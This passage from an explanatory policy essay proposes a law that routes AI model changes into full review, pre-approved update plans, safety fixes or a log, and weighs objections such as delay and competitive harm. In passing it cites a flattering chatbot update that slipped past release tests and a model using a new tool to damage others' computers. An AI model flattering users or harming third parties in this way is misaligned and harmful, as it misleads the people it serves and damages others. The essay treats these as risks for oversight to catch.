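They think the developers that the threshold misses are a more serious problem. A company that spent $50 million adding tools to an open model would stay below the threshold even if the result was as dangerous as the hypothetical provider's system. They have no good answer for models behind the frontier if such abilities spread widely. A size limit therefore works well for routine reports, which would burden small firms, but a law's trigger for dangerous capabilities should apply to every developer.

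### A combined design

No regime in the opening table combines a wait for dangerous changes with advance approval of routine ones, a log for the rest and an exception for urgent repairs. A law that did so would divide the invented year's 65 changes as follows:

| Route | Changes | Number | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | Base model, command tool, longer thinking time | 3 | 30 days |
| Pre-approved plan | Retrained versions, looser classifier | 13 | None if the update passes its tests |
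| Safety fix | Restored versions, tighter filters and similar repairs | 4 | None, with notice within two days |
| Log | Minor changes to prompts, routing and speed | 45 | None |

The provider would notify officials before its staff used the new base model in their ordinary work. A few outside partners could also use it during the 30-day review. The provider would also wait before adding either the command tool or the longer thinking time, and the public would keep using the existing version in the meantime.

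Officials would approve a plan for later updates along with the base model, as the FDA does for some medical devices. Each update would have to stay within the capability and drift limits, measured against the reviewed version, and the classifier would have to block at least 99 per cent of a fixed set of attacks. The flattering April version and the looser August classifier would fail. So would the sixth retrained version, unless the provider had first reversed some of the accumulated losses. The provider could repair and retest any update that failed, or ask for a full review.

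OpenAI's April 2025 update would fail only if the plan included a test for flattery. OpenAI had no such release test then, so a plan based on its existing tests would have let the update through. The provider would therefore also have to monitor complaints and keep the previous version ready to restore.

With three full reviews a year, the provider would average 0.25 open cases. Ten such providers would together average about 2.5, compared with 53 if every change had to wait. If their filings arrived at random, more than four cases would be open only about a tenth of the time, so four review teams would usually be enough. The authority could still fall behind if several rivals launched new models together, but it would be less likely to develop a backlog like the EPA's.

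If officials missed the deadline for a full review, the public release would stay on hold, but the partners would keep their access. Delay does less harm here than it does with a new medicine, because most users still have the previous model. A company launching its first product would have no earlier model to offer, so the law should limit extensions and require officials to give reasons for them.

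A provider might call an ordinary update a safety fix to avoid the tests. The law could limit immediate fixes to restoring a reviewed version, switching off a feature, blocking more requests or adding an instruction that corrects a known fault. Even these can do harm, as when a filter that blocks questions about overdoses stops someone from getting urgent advice. The notice would let officials check for such effects within days.

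The 45 logged changes could also add up to a large one, so the provider should run the plan's tests on the live system every month. This would also detect drift that no update had caused. Officials could inspect one in ten log entries, or about 45 a year across ten providers, and order a full review if a change had taken the wrong route.

### The case against any wait

Waiting periods can harm people by delaying improvements. Suppose a retrained model reduces unsafe answers to medication questions from 3 per cent to 2 per cent, and users ask a million such questions a day. A 30-day wait would expose them to 300,000 unsafe answers that the update would have prevented. This is a strong argument against making every update wait. Under the combined design, the retrained version could go out as soon as it passed its tests. But if the improvement came only with a new base model, users would still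 have to wait.

Another objection is that officials will miss many problems before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that no widely used model is safe in itself, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it, so the developer has to keep monitoring it. Monitoring protects better against faults that the provider can reverse, such as a chatbot's flattering tone. It is much less useful once the provider has published a dangerous model's weights, or once a model has used a new tool to damage someone else's computers.

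Delay can also hurt people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers widely gain the same abilities. If defenders wait 30 days for a better model, they lose part of that period. OpenAI nevertheless calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. Giving defenders access during the review would avoid much of this harm, though small hospitals and volunteer software projects might not be chosen.

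Companies also fear losing customers to rivals that do not have to wait. The hypothetical provider's three reviews would delay its most valuable launches by up to 30 days each. A law can reduce this disadvantage by covering every company, foreign or domestic, that serves the country's users, but domestic companies could still lose business abroad.

Common rules could reduce the competitive disadvantage a company faces when it acts cautiously. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation put it at such a disadvantage. It now wants developers to agree on thresholds at which each must show that its safeguards work before going further. The proposal does not specify the thresholds or how a developer would pass the checks.

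Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that looser rules in one country could attract laboratories from another. In medicine, however, Europe once had less demanding rules than the United States and later moved towards the American standard. This is only partly reassuring for AI. A foreign drug company usually needs local approval and local doctors to sell its products, but anyone with suitable computers can download and run a foreign model's published weights.
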